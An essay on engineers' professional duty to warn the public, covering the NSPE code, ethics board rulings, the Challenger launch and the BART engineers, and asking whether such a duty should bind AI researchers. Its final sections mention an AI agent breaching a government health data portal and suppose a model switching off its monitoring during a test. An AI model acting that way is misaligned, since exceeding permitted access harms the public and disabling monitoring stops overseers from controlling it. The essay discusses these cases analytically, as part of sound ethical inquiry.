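# Engineers' duty to warn the public as a model for AI researchers

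## What the engineers' code requires when public safety is at risk

In many countries, engineers accept a duty to warn. An engineer who learns at work of a danger to the public must tell the people at risk, or an authority that can protect them, even if the employer objects. Some engineers and writers on ethics believe that people who build advanced AI should accept the same duty.

Kaplan-Leiserson (2015) collected early calls of this kind in *Designing the Future*, written for the magazine of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Several came from engineers who wanted their profession to lead the debate about the long-term effects of AI and other new technology. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) makes a more formal proposal for a single profession of AI developers with one binding code. Part of the reasoning is that a shared code would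 give developers more bargaining power, because an employer has little to gain from replacing one who objects if the replacement has to follow the same code. The rules engineers have agreed to are more specific than "public safety first", and they bind fewer engineers than outsiders tend to think.

### The clauses on public safety

American discussions usually start from NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, last revised in July 2019. NSPE was founded in 1934 and takes members from all branches of engineering. The first canon of its code, I.1, is the paramount clause, which requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." The clause applies to all of an engineer's professional work and needs no specific trigger, but it doesn't prescribe a specific act or name anyone the engineer must tell. Another canon obliges engineers to act for employers and clients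 as "faithful agents or trustees", but "paramount" means that public safety takes priority when the two duties conflict. Schwartz (2017), writing as NSPE's general counsel in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, contrasted this with the position of lawyers and physicians, who owe their first obligation to the client or patient.

Clause II.1.a contains the duty to warn in the narrower sense. It applies when someone overrules the engineer's judgment under circumstances that "endanger life or property". The engineer must then notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". Because of the "and", telling only the employer or client may not be enough. The clause doesn't specify which authority the engineer should approach, how soon, how probable the danger has to be, or who decides whether an outside body is "appropriate". Schwartz conceded that such wording gives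 engineers no clear guidance about where to report. But he added that, on the general view, an engineer who has reported to the appropriate authorities has met the obligation, even if the authorities then do nothing. The code also permits engineers to express technical opinions in public when they know the facts and the subject, but no clause obliges them to go to the press.

Clause II.1.c of the code requires engineers to get the employer's or client's permission before passing on anything learned in the work, "except as authorized or required by law or this Code". Clause II.1.a requires notification, so an engineer who notifies an authority under it does not break this confidentiality rule. But clause III.4 forbids disclosing a client's or employer's confidential business affairs, and it has no such exception. Schwartz thought a confidentiality agreement cannot prevent disclosure when the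 information involves a serious violation of law or a danger to the public. That is a view about professional ethics, and a court might still hold the engineer to the contract.

Clause II.1.f requires an engineer who knows of "any alleged violation of this Code" to report it to "appropriate professional bodies" and, "when relevant", to public authorities, and then to cooperate with them. The duty applies whether or not anyone is in danger. The drafters left the engineer to judge how solid an allegation has to be and when public authorities are relevant. Engineers Canada's *Guideline on the duty to report* (2024) describes a similar obligation to report the conduct of another person or group in order to protect the public. The clause makes most sense if engineering is a "self-policing profession", as NSPE's ethics board described it in *Duty To Report Violation*. According to a note at the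 end of the code, its provisions apply to real persons, whatever the form of the business they work in. An engineer can therefore use II.1.f against a fellow engineer who approved an unsafe part, but it is of little use against a company or a manager who is not an engineer.

### Rulings of the Board of Ethical Review

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on cases, each about an unnamed "Engineer A". NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* carries a notice that the opinions are not legal advice, but they are still the best evidence of what the clauses mean when an engineer's job is at risk.

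In Case 82-5, an engineer at a large industrial company with defence contracts reviewed subcontractors' plans. In memoranda to his superiors, he warned that one subcontractor's submission would cause excessive cost and delay, and he urged a redesign. Management rejected his comments, put a critical memorandum in his file, and then placed him on three months' probation with a threat of dismissal. He asked whether he had an obligation, or a right, to keep pressing the matter or to report it. Nobody's safety was at stake, but NSPE's board still considered the question because large public expenditures bear on public "welfare". It concluded that he had "an ethical right" to continue as a matter of personal conscience, but no obligation to do so.

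If engineers have only a right to report, they may either report or stay silent without doing wrong, but if they have a duty, staying silent is misconduct. Neither a right nor a duty protects the engineer's job, and the board said that an engineer who blows the whistle "may well have to pay the price of loss of employment". (Whistleblowing means disclosing a danger or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command, usually outside the organisation.) The ruling also suggests that "welfare" carries much less weight than "safety", although the two stand side by side in the paramount clause.

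Case 88-6 did involve safety. A city engineer saw that the sewage plant could not handle the waste from local canneries in the rainy season. She told the city administrator, who replied that "we will face the problem when it comes". She also spoke privately to members of the city council. The administrator ordered her to discuss the problem only with him. When she raised it again with other officials, he put a technician in charge of the sanitary system and placed the engineer on probation. She kept advising the technician in secret. When heavy storms came, the ponds were about to spill waste into the river. State law required this condition to be reported to the state water pollution control authority.

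In NSPE's *Whistleblowing*, the opinion on the case, the board held that she had failed in her duty, even though she had done more than many employees would. City officials were not the "proper authorities", because the administrator and council members were themselves disregarding the law. The proper authorities were probably state officials. Giving up responsibility for the plant also did not count as withdrawing from the project. The board could not fix the exact moment at which she should have gone outside the city government, but it suggested that she should have done so once she was reasonably certain that neither the administrator nor the council would act and, in her professional judgment, a danger to public health and safety was probable. It accepted that whistleblowers often lose their jobs but declined to treat this as an excuse.

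The case was easier than most because the engineer was a public servant, which the board thought made her obligation particularly clear, and because state law already designated an agency to receive the report. The opinion would be much less help to an engineer who foresees a danger that no agency is responsible for handling.

The following year, in Case 89-7, the board considered confidentiality. A client hired an engineer to inspect the structure of an occupied 60-year-old apartment building before a sale, on terms that kept the report confidential. The structure was sound, but the client confided that the electrical and mechanical systems violated the applicable codes and made clear that he would make no repairs. The engineer told the client that the occupants could get hurt and mentioned the conversation briefly in his report, but informed no one else. In NSPE's *Duty To Report Safety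 Violations*, the board held that his failure to inform anyone else was unethical. It acknowledged that clause III.4 makes no exception to confidentiality, but read the exception in II.1.c together with the duty to notify in II.1.a and concluded that public safety must take precedence.

This is a generous reading of II.1.a. The client had listened to a warning and done nothing, which is not overruling an engineering judgment in the ordinary sense, and the defects lay outside both the engineer's assignment and his field. NSPE's board evidently regards a refusal to act as close enough to overruling. In a later opinion, the board also approved of a consultant who tells every client at the outset that he will have to report public dangers he discovers. The board remarked that the law does not protect the confidentiality of an engineer's dealings with a client as it does an attorney's.

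Mere suspicion of a danger does not oblige an engineer to report it to outside authorities. In Case 97-13, an engineer inspecting a bridge for pavement damage noticed an apparent defect in a wall, near where a police officer's car had broken through and fallen into the river. He suspected that the defect had contributed to the officer's death and told his client, who informed the public agency that owned the project. At the client's request, he left the defect out of his final report but kept it in his notes. The board approved because his view rested on a visual inspection, nothing indicated that he had structural expertise, and going to another public authority before seeing whether the agency would act would have been an overreaction. He still had to follow up and see that the agency corrected the problem. The engineer in the apartment case also lacked relevant expertise, but the result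 was different, probably because the client had admitted the violations.

NSPE's board retold the bridge case in an opinion about a quality control engineer at "Boilco", a boiler manufacturer. His situation is closer to that of most industrial employees. He tested cheaper valves and switches from a new supplier, found them inferior and possibly unsafe, and rejected the first shipment. His supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled him. When he took his concerns to senior management, the supervisor fired him for insubordination, and he then contacted a federal agency. The board found his report justified, partly because he had first tried in good faith to use the company's internal channels. It also found the dismissal unethical. The board was asked only whether he had acted ethically, so strictly its opinion confirms a right to report, though by the reasoning of Case 88-6 he probably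 had a duty to report as well.

### Whom the code binds

NSPE's members agree to follow its code, but a professional society can only reprimand, suspend or expel a member. Licensed engineers can face a more serious penalty, because a state licensing board can suspend or withdraw their licences. *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* explains that the states regulate professions. State statutes provide for disciplinary proceedings against licensees who break the state's rules of professional conduct, which are separate from NSPE's code.

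Most American engineers have no licence to lose. Swenty and Swenty (2023), in *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions*, examined the licensing laws of the fifty states, four territories and the District of Columbia and found exemptions from licensing in all 55. Thirty-eight states exempt manufacturing engineers, which is known as the industrial exemption. The same number exempt people in defence, space or aerospace, the sector in which Roger Boisjoly worked when he opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and fifteen exempt people in research and development. In 1978 only 30% of about one million practising engineers held a licence, and Swenty and Swenty report that most engineering graduates still do not.

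Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, and as such laws spread, industrial firms began in 1940 to seek exemptions for their employees instead of opposing licensing outright. Defenders of the exemptions argue that a large manufacturer already bears liability for its products. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers adds that many firms operate in several states with different licensing laws. Opponents point to accidents such as the 2018 gas pipeline explosion in Lawrence, Massachusetts, which killed one person and injured 21. The state afterward ended its exemption for engineering work done for gas companies. NSPE's 2023 position statement *Licensure Exemptions* calls for an end to all such exemptions, on the ground that someone in the decision chain should have "a duty to safety that overrides all other considerations."

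The liability argument has some force, since liability gives the company a reason to be careful. But it places no personal duty on the employee who sees the danger first, and the paramount clause is meant to create that duty. An engineer in an exempt job can still get a licence or join NSPE, as the professional engineer at Boilco shows, but then the duty applies only because the engineer volunteered for it.

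Quebec's disciplinary register gives some idea of how a code with legal force is enforced. An independent tribunal hears complaints against members of the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (OIQ), the province's professional order. The duty to warn is in article 2.03 of the OIQ's *Code of ethics of engineers*, which requires an engineer who considers that works endanger public safety to notify the order "or the persons responsible for such work". Mackenzie, Kesavan and colleagues (2025), in *Canary in the Mine*, used a language model to extract the violations from 387 disciplinary decisions issued between 2010 and 2024. They counted 668 violations, of which one was of article 2.03. By comparison, 93 were of article 3.02.01 alone, which concerns integrity towards clients, and 54 were of an article on independence and conflicts of interest. The researchers checked 77 of the decisions by hand and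 found that the model had missed no violations, so an undercount is unlikely.

The single violation in fifteen years is at least as likely to mean that failure to report is hard to prove as that Quebec's engineers nearly always report dangers. Mackenzie and colleagues caution that the register covers only reported and adjudicated cases, and they found the highest rates for infractions that are easy to demonstrate. To establish a breach of article 2.03, the prosecution would have to show that the engineer thought the works dangerous and told neither the order nor those in charge. The article uses "or" where NSPE's clause uses "and", so an engineer can comply just by speaking to the person running the site. Failure to report also seldom leaves documents behind, unlike misused seals and undisclosed interests, which usually do.

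### De George's five conditions

The clauses and rulings so far concern reports to an employer, a professional body or a public authority. Going to the public is a further step, and in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) it appears as the form of whistleblowing that raises the most ethical questions. The philosopher Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for it, with engineers in large corporations in mind, which Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces. Going public about an unsafe product is morally permissible under three conditions:

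1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has made the concern known to superiors.
3. Getting no satisfaction there, the employee has exhausted the channels within the company, up to and including the board of directors.

The last two amount to escalation, raising a concern step by step before taking it outside. For going public to be obligatory, De George added two more:

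4. The employee has documented evidence that would persuade a reasonable and impartial observer that the company is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

*The De George Criteria* gives a version from 1990 in which the fifth condition is only a "reasonable chance of success", which is much easier to meet. An employee can often judge that a newspaper story or a public hearing has a reasonable chance of stopping a product, but strong evidence that it will do so is rarely available in advance. Under the stricter wording, almost no one would have a duty to go public, though nearly everyone would have a right to.

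De George's threshold for a duty is higher than the ethics board's. In Case 88-6, the board faulted the city engineer for not reporting to the state when, in her own professional judgment, a danger was probable. It did not ask whether the state would have listened. The two positions are compatible as long as they concern different audiences. A regulator can keep an incomplete report confidential while investigating it, but a public accusation harms the company immediately, even if it is wrong. There is also a case for not requiring employees to sacrifice their careers when a warning would achieve nothing. The demand for documents is harder to defend where the company controls them, because the company can then prevent the duty from arising by withholding test results from employees who would report them.

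## Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died. A joint in one of its two booster rockets had leaked. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters for NASA, had recommended against launching in the cold, and their managers had reversed the recommendation. Roger Boisjoly and one other engineer argued hardest against the reversal. Boisjoly described the events in a talk at MIT a year later and published his account as *Ethical Decisions* (1987). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, took testimony from the engineers and managers on both sides.

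### Why cold weakened the seal

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. At ignition, the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap behind the rings by about a millimetre. The rubber had to spring outward and fill the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and does this more slowly. Boisjoly compared sealing the gap with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring sealed late, gas could blow past it ("blow-by"), and by then the joint might have opened too far for the backup ring to work.

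In December 1982 NASA had formally classified the joint as a part with no reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. But managers at NASA and Thiokol kept assuming that the second ring would hold in most cases.

### Warnings in 1985

In January 1985 a shuttle flew after record cold, with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly inspected the recovered boosters and found that gas had passed the primary ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black. He blamed the cold and told NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, a chapter of his account, he writes that NASA managers made him soften this conclusion for the higher review boards. The version that reached the most senior board in February didn't mention temperature.

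Thiokol then tested the rubber ring between metal plates. At 100°F the ring kept contact as the plates separated. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Boisjoly's managers thought the results too sensitive to release, and NASA did not see them until July.

By then engineers had found a worse problem on a flight from April. The primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eaten into the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a formal "launch constraint", which should have held up later flights until someone resolved the problem. He then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger. The officials above him who approved launches did not know about the constraint.

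On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in one of the joints between segments, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order--loss of human life." He asked for a full-time team to fix the joint but did not ask for the flights to stop. His boss signed the memo too, but stamped it "company private", so few people saw it. In August Thiokol set up a task force, and managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters, which had the power to ground the shuttle. The managers called the seal problem critical but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission later judged that the briefing contained enough detail to require a repair before the next flight.

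The task force had little support. Boisjoly complained in a report on 4 October that a purchase request had to pass through six to eight people before anyone ordered the item, and he never received a reply. That month he addressed about 130 seal specialists at an engineering conference, his only outside audience before the accident. Marshall had instructed him not to convey how urgent the problem was, so he asked the specialists for design ideas but did not warn them.

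### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. Robert Ebeling, a manager on the booster project, called Allan McDonald, the project's director, at the launch site. McDonald obtained a forecast of 26°F for the planned launch time and asked Lund's engineers to prepare a recommendation. The engineers expected the O-rings to be at 27 to 29°F.

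The main call, between Utah, Marshall and the launch site, began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Boisjoly and his colleagues presented their charts, and Lund recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Joseph Kilminster, the vice president for boosters, supported him. NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger. He said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data since October.

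NASA's main objection was that blow-by had also occurred on a flight in October 1985, when the O-rings were at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to separate good flights from bad ones. Mulloy called the data inconclusive. He also objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that under a 53°F limit NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by keeping its recommendation.

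The objection had some merit. Thiokol's own test had shown that at 75°F the rubber lost contact for longer than the whole ignition phase, so the engineers could not say that the seal failed only in cold weather. But that was a reason to worry about every flight, and it hardly justified launching in much colder weather.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted thirty. According to Boisjoly in *Telecon Meeting*, Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, began by saying that they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, the other engineer who kept objecting, sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the blackened grease and told them to look. No one answered either of them. Mason, Kilminster, Lund and a fourth vice president, Calvin Wiggins, then decided without the engineers. Mason asked quietly whether he was the only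 one who wanted to fly, and no one replied. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four voted to launch.

Mason's technical argument was that O-rings with deep cuts had still sealed in tests, which left a wide margin for erosion. Boisjoly thought this did not address his concern, which was that a cold ring would not seal in the first place. Lund explained his vote differently to the Rogers Commission. He said that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't.

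At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one, including Boisjoly, spoke. Boisjoly left the room angry and wrote in his notebook that he hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe. He told the Commission that managers had a right to decide once they had heard their engineers, and that he had seen no point in doing more.

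McDonald continued after the call, telling Mulloy and Reinartz that if the decision were his, he would cancel the launch because of the O-rings, the ice on the pad and the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships. He added that he would not want to explain the decision to launch to a board of inquiry. They told him that it was not his concern. Shortly afterwards they phoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, about the ships but did not mention the O-rings. Reinartz had decided earlier that evening not to take the matter to Aldrich. Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, could each have stopped the countdown, but none of them knew that Thiokol had objected.

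Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning with its joints at about 31°F, 22 degrees below the engineers' limit. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, later called the O-ring joint "the secret seal" because no astronaut he knew of had heard about it. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, asked Mulloy to imagine a two-hour argument with Boeing over whether a wing would fall off, and said, "I think I would tell the pilot."

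Before the launch, Boisjoly argued against launching within his company and on a call with its customer. He did not contact the crew, the press or any outside body. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, he writes that every engineer who opposed the launch kept to the normal chain of command.

### Testimony and its consequences

Boisjoly went public after the accident. Company lawyers told the witnesses to answer the Commission with yes or no and to volunteer nothing. Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald ignored this advice at a closed hearing on 14 February 1986. A few days later Boisjoly handed a Commission member a packet of his memos, and on 25 February he read the July memo aloud in public.

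His account of the aftermath, the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, describes how Thiokol gradually excluded him. The company named him coordinator for the seal redesign, while a senior executive secretly ordered that he be kept away from NASA. The same executive rebuked him for airing the company's problems in public. McDonald also lost his position. When the two men described their new assignments to the Commission in May, its chairman was visibly upset, and Congress and the press criticized Thiokol. The company then restored both men to their former positions. It presented McDonald's return as a promotion to head the redesign, but Boisjoly maintains that McDonald only got his old job back and that his own restoration was superficial. Boisjoly stopped working in July 1986, took extended sick leave and then received long-term disability pay at 60% of his salary. The American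 Association for the Advancement of Science later gave him its Prize for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility.

Boisjoly is the main witness to much of this, and Thiokol's managers would surely tell some of it differently. But the reassignments are not in doubt, and they came after he had answered questions from a presidential commission, which is about as official a channel as a witness can use.

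### Vaughan on how the risk became routine

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overridden their engineers to accommodate a major customer, and that the Marshall Space Flight Center had failed to report the problem to its superiors. *Power to Explore*, a history of the center, describes how this interpretation came to dominate later accounts, and how some journalists treated the decisions almost as crimes.

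The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had not knowingly broken safety rules. Over several years, engineers and managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol had examined each new sign of O-ring damage through NASA's official procedures, explained it and accepted it. The damage they had accepted then became the baseline for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

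The documents from before January 1986 support her. In February 1985, after the flight that alarmed Boisjoly, Thiokol formally concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable", and Boisjoly took part in the reviews. One of the charts he showed on the evening before the launch explained why it had been reasonable to keep flying at normal temperatures. McDonald himself signed a letter in December 1985 asking NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although no one had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who had proposed the closure to McDonald, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it."

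Her account is harder to apply to the final evening. Hardy testified that the discussion resembled many earlier reviews, and Russell thought so too. But Boisjoly and Lund said the burden of proof had been reversed, and the engineers were asking NASA to stay within its experience. Even if no one broke a rule, four managers chose to set aside a recommendation they had supported an hour earlier.

### Tufte's criticism of the charts

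Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, put much of the blame on the engineers. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he pointed out that they plotted O-ring damage against temperature in none of their 13 charts and left out the flights without damage. He argued that a scatterplot of all the flights would have shown more damage at lower temperatures, and that no one would then have dared to launch.

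Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers had tried to get the temperatures for all the launches but did not have them. Tufte's plot also mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, which can differ by more than ten degrees. His damage index measured the wrong thing, because it combined erosion, heating and blow-by into one score. The engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all, and the relevant sign of that was blow-by. The blow-by at 53°F had been far more extensive than at 75°F, and the grease was jet black instead of grey.

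Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his point about missing data is strong. His reply also shows how thin the engineers' case was, because only those two flights had shown blow-by in the joints between segments. Tufte was right that the undamaged flights mattered. When the Commission plotted every flight, it found O-ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and only three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above. It blamed both NASA and Thiokol for never doing this analysis. But Tufte was much too confident that such a plot would have changed the vote, since the managers were asking for proof of failure and a correlation would not have provided it.

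### Did Boisjoly have a duty to go further?

Students who use Texas A&M University's *The Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster* have to decide what, if anything, Boisjoly should have done differently, given that he had a family and poor prospects of another job. By 11 p.m., he had clearly met two of De George's conditions for going public, since the danger was grave and he had told his superiors. He had not exhausted the company's channels, because the chief executive and the board were still above Mason. Boisjoly had about twelve hours before the launch, most of them at night. His documents had just failed to persuade NASA's specialists, though those specialists were hardly impartial. He also lacked strong evidence that calling a newspaper would stop the countdown.

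On a strict reading, then, Boisjoly had neither a duty nor permission to go public. That seems wrong, given that he feared seven people might die in the morning. A rule that requires an employee to go through every level up to the board suits a defective product that will be on sale for years, but it needs an exception for emergencies.

A call to Aldrich or the launch director would have required less justification than a call to the press. Mulloy and Reinartz had already set the warning aside, so by the reasoning of NSPE's sewage plant ruling, the proper authority was someone beyond them. Thomas testified that he would not have launched had he known of the 53°F limit. That is easier to say after the accident, but Boisjoly would have lost little by calling. His silence when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed is also hard to defend, because it let Reinartz tell his own director that Thiokol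 and Marshall were unanimous.

Boisjoly had more time in the autumn of 1985, but he was still willing to see the shuttle fly in normal weather. Ebeling went further and told colleagues on the task force that Thiokol should ship no more motors. When asked whether he had voiced this concern, Ebeling answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Boisjoly later endorsed a stricter standard than the one he had followed. He quoted a 1967 article by the engineer Adolph Ackerman, who urged engineers to speak through normal channels first and, when these fail, "through whatever avenues we can find."

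### The BART engineers

Three engineers at BART, the San Francisco area's new railway, had gone further in 1972. Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee doubted the safety of the automatic train control system. When their managers did not act, they took their concerns to a member of BART's board, who made the concerns public. The board sided with management, and BART fired all three engineers in March. That October, a control failure sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont, injuring several people.

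The engineers had reached the board, as De George's third condition requires, and they had months to do so. They sued, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) filed a brief in support, arguing that an engineer's employment contract contains an implied duty to protect the public, so an employer who fires an engineer for carrying out that duty breaks the contract. The engineers settled out of court, and no judge ruled on the argument.

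## Does the duty carry over to AI researchers?

In the BART case the IEEE based its argument on the employment contracts of engineers. Many people who build advanced AI trained as mathematicians, physicists or computer scientists, and few of them have ever agreed to an engineering code. The case for giving them a duty to warn therefore starts from the work they do. It has four premises:

1. The work can gravely harm people who never agreed to the risk.
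2. The people who do it know things about the danger that the public cannot find out.
3. Their employers have reasons to stay silent.
4. Anyone who contributes to a danger owes a warning to those exposed to it.

If all four are true, a researcher who learns of such a danger has a duty to warn.

In *Setting a Higher Bar*, the legal scholar Sharma (2023) compares AI with older professions whose mistakes can harm people other than the client. A city commissions a bridge, but its citizens suffer if the bridge collapses. A client with less to lose than the public doesn't demand enough caution. She also expects AI companies to sacrifice safety when they would otherwise lose a competitive advantage. Insiders also know more than outsiders, who can test a released model but can't see a company's tests of unreleased ones unless the company shares the results.

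### Davis's complicity theory

The last premise is a moral claim that owes most to the philosopher Michael Davis. The standard theory, De George's, justifies whistleblowing by the harm it prevents. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Davis argued that this theory does not fit what we know about real whistleblowers, and he derived the obligation from complicity instead. On his account, employees must speak out if they justifiably believe that their organisation is doing serious wrong and that their work will contribute to it unless they reveal what they know. He tested this account on Boisjoly's testimony to the Rogers Commission, which came after the crew had died, too late to prevent the harm Boisjoly had feared.

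The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* identifies a practical difference between the two theories. For De George, a whistleblower's chance of success helps to decide whether there is a duty at all. For Davis it matters much less, because the aim is to stop taking part in the wrong. An AI researcher who expects the company to carry on anyway could stay silent under De George's conditions but not under Davis's. However, governments protect whistleblowers, which would be hard to explain if disclosures only cleared consciences.

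Davis's theory also does not fully support the argument, because it requires serious wrongdoing and plenty of dangerous work is not wrong. A company that tests a hazardous model carefully and tells the authorities what it finds may be doing nothing its staff have to expose. The premise becomes more plausible if the wrong is putting people at grave risk while hiding that risk from them.

Resignation is a further difficulty. Davis's account covers only current insiders, and someone who leaves a company stops contributing to at least its future work. A researcher could therefore escape complicity by resigning without warning the people at risk. A duty to warn that also covers former employees would have to rest on preventing harm, or on the company's continued use of what they built.

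The duty is also hard to apply to safety researchers, who often know most about the danger but whose work is meant to reduce it. They still contribute to the danger if managers cite their work as a reason to go ahead and the researchers know it doesn't justify the decision.

### The computing codes

Computing societies accepted much of this long before the current debate. In 1999, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) jointly issued a *Code of Ethics* for software engineers, written by a task force that included Davis. Clause 1.04 requires software engineers to disclose to "appropriate persons or authorities" any "actual or potential danger" that they reasonably believe to be associated with software.

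This is broader than the duty in NSPE's code. It applies even if nobody has overruled the engineer, and a potential danger is enough. The duty of confidentiality is also weaker, since clause 2.05 requires engineers to keep secrets only where that is "consistent with the public interest". Clause 5.12 tells managers not to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. Under separate rules for breaches of the code itself, a software engineer should first speak to the people involved, and should go to the authorities when speaking to them is clearly impossible, counter-productive or dangerous. The IEEE-CS/ACM Joint Task Force described these as the whistle-blowing clauses.

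The same breadth makes the duty vague. The words "as appropriate" qualify the clauses on disclosure, confidentiality and reporting, and the preamble says the code is not an algorithm for ethical decisions. The code says it applies to anyone "claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer", which would include most people who write code at an AI company, even if they have never heard of it.

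The ACM's own code, revised in 2018, comes closer to AI. It obliges members to report signs of risks that might result in harm, and states that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act. It calls for extraordinary care with machine learning systems and requires members to report issues that might result in major risk. An ACM member at an AI company therefore already has a duty to warn, although the ACM can do very little to enforce it.

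### Proposals for licensing

NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" to be legally required to meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. It also wants the other technical staff on such projects to put public safety first. NSPE's statement mentions energy, water, healthcare and transport, which suggests it is aimed at people like the engineer who connects an AI system to a water plant. It is much less clear whether someone who trains a general-purpose model has a "direct" impact on safety. And if states copied their industrial exemptions into the new rules, most employees of AI companies would be exempt anyway.

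In a 2025 law review article, Sharma proposed a separate profession of AI engineering. Congress or the states would first pass a law requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. A licensing body made up of AI engineers would then decide who needs a licence, what training and examinations to require, and when to revoke one. It would also write a binding code of conduct and technical guidelines. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a professional tribunal, which could impose a fine, probation, suspension or loss of the licence. People harmed by careless work could sue for malpractice, and courts would judge the engineer's conduct by the profession's own standards. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for their doctors.

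As an example of what this would prevent, she cites the hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and prediction that developers produced during the COVID-19 pandemic, some within four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested them. None was ready for use on patients, but hospitals were already using some. Under her scheme, such errors would count as malpractice.

In her 2023 essay, Sharma described the licence as a shield. An engineer told to skip a safety check could refuse, and a company that insisted would expose itself to liability. At Boilco, both the engineer and the supervisor who overruled and fired him were licensed, so the licence alone would not protect engineers much, though the company's liability might. Sharma also thinks companies should have to share information about serious risks with the rest of the profession, which is the part of her plan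 closest to a duty to warn. Most of the plan concerns building systems properly and refusing to build them badly.

A law limited to commercial products could also miss a model a company uses only internally, unless the licensing body defined "building AI" more broadly. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security specialist Schneier (2024) saw the appeal of her idea but doubted it was feasible.

### A breach and a forecast

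The extent of the duty would depend on what the researcher knows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

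Suppose an employee learns of such a breach within days and urges the company to tell the government, but managers refuse. The delay does not show that this happened at OpenAI, or that anyone there failed in a duty. NSPE's clause II.1.a would apply only in part. Managers would have overruled the employee's judgment, but a breach of a data portal does not obviously "endanger life or property". The software engineers' clause fits better, because it covers any danger to the public. Since the government runs the scheme, the employee would know whom to tell, and could say what had happened and when. The government could then close the security gap and check what the agent had reached.

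It would be harder to judge when a researcher should report outside the company. The company should report its own breach, and it needs some time to establish the facts. In the sewage plant case, NSPE's ethics board said the duty to report outside began once the engineer was reasonably certain that no one inside would act. Three months seems a long time to wait for that certainty when an agency's systems may still be vulnerable.

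A researcher may believe that future models could escape human control. The possible harm is far greater than in the engineers' cases, but the conditions that trigger the engineers' duty hardly apply. The researcher has made no finding about a particular system, so nobody has overruled one. There is no obvious agency to notify, and everyone is at risk. People outside the companies have also argued over this belief in public for years, so it is not inside knowledge. The bridge inspector in NSPE's Case 97-13 had at least seen a defect in a particular wall, and the board still thought it too early for him to go to another authority. A researcher with such a forecast has a right to speak and perhaps a good reason to, but not a duty under anything like the engineers' rule.

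The duty would carry over if a researcher saw a particular model switch off its monitoring in a test, recommended shutting it down, and heard that the company would keep using it. The researcher would then have a finding about an existing system that outsiders could not make for themselves, and the company would have overruled the recommendation. The researcher might be unable to say how likely a disaster was, but neither could Boisjoly, and the O-ring data were open to dispute. The required probability ought to fall as the possible harm grows, because with enough lives at stake, waiting until disaster is probable would be too late. But the evidence should still concern a particular system, or anyone with a sufficiently alarming theory would have a duty to report it.

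### No licence and no disciplinary body

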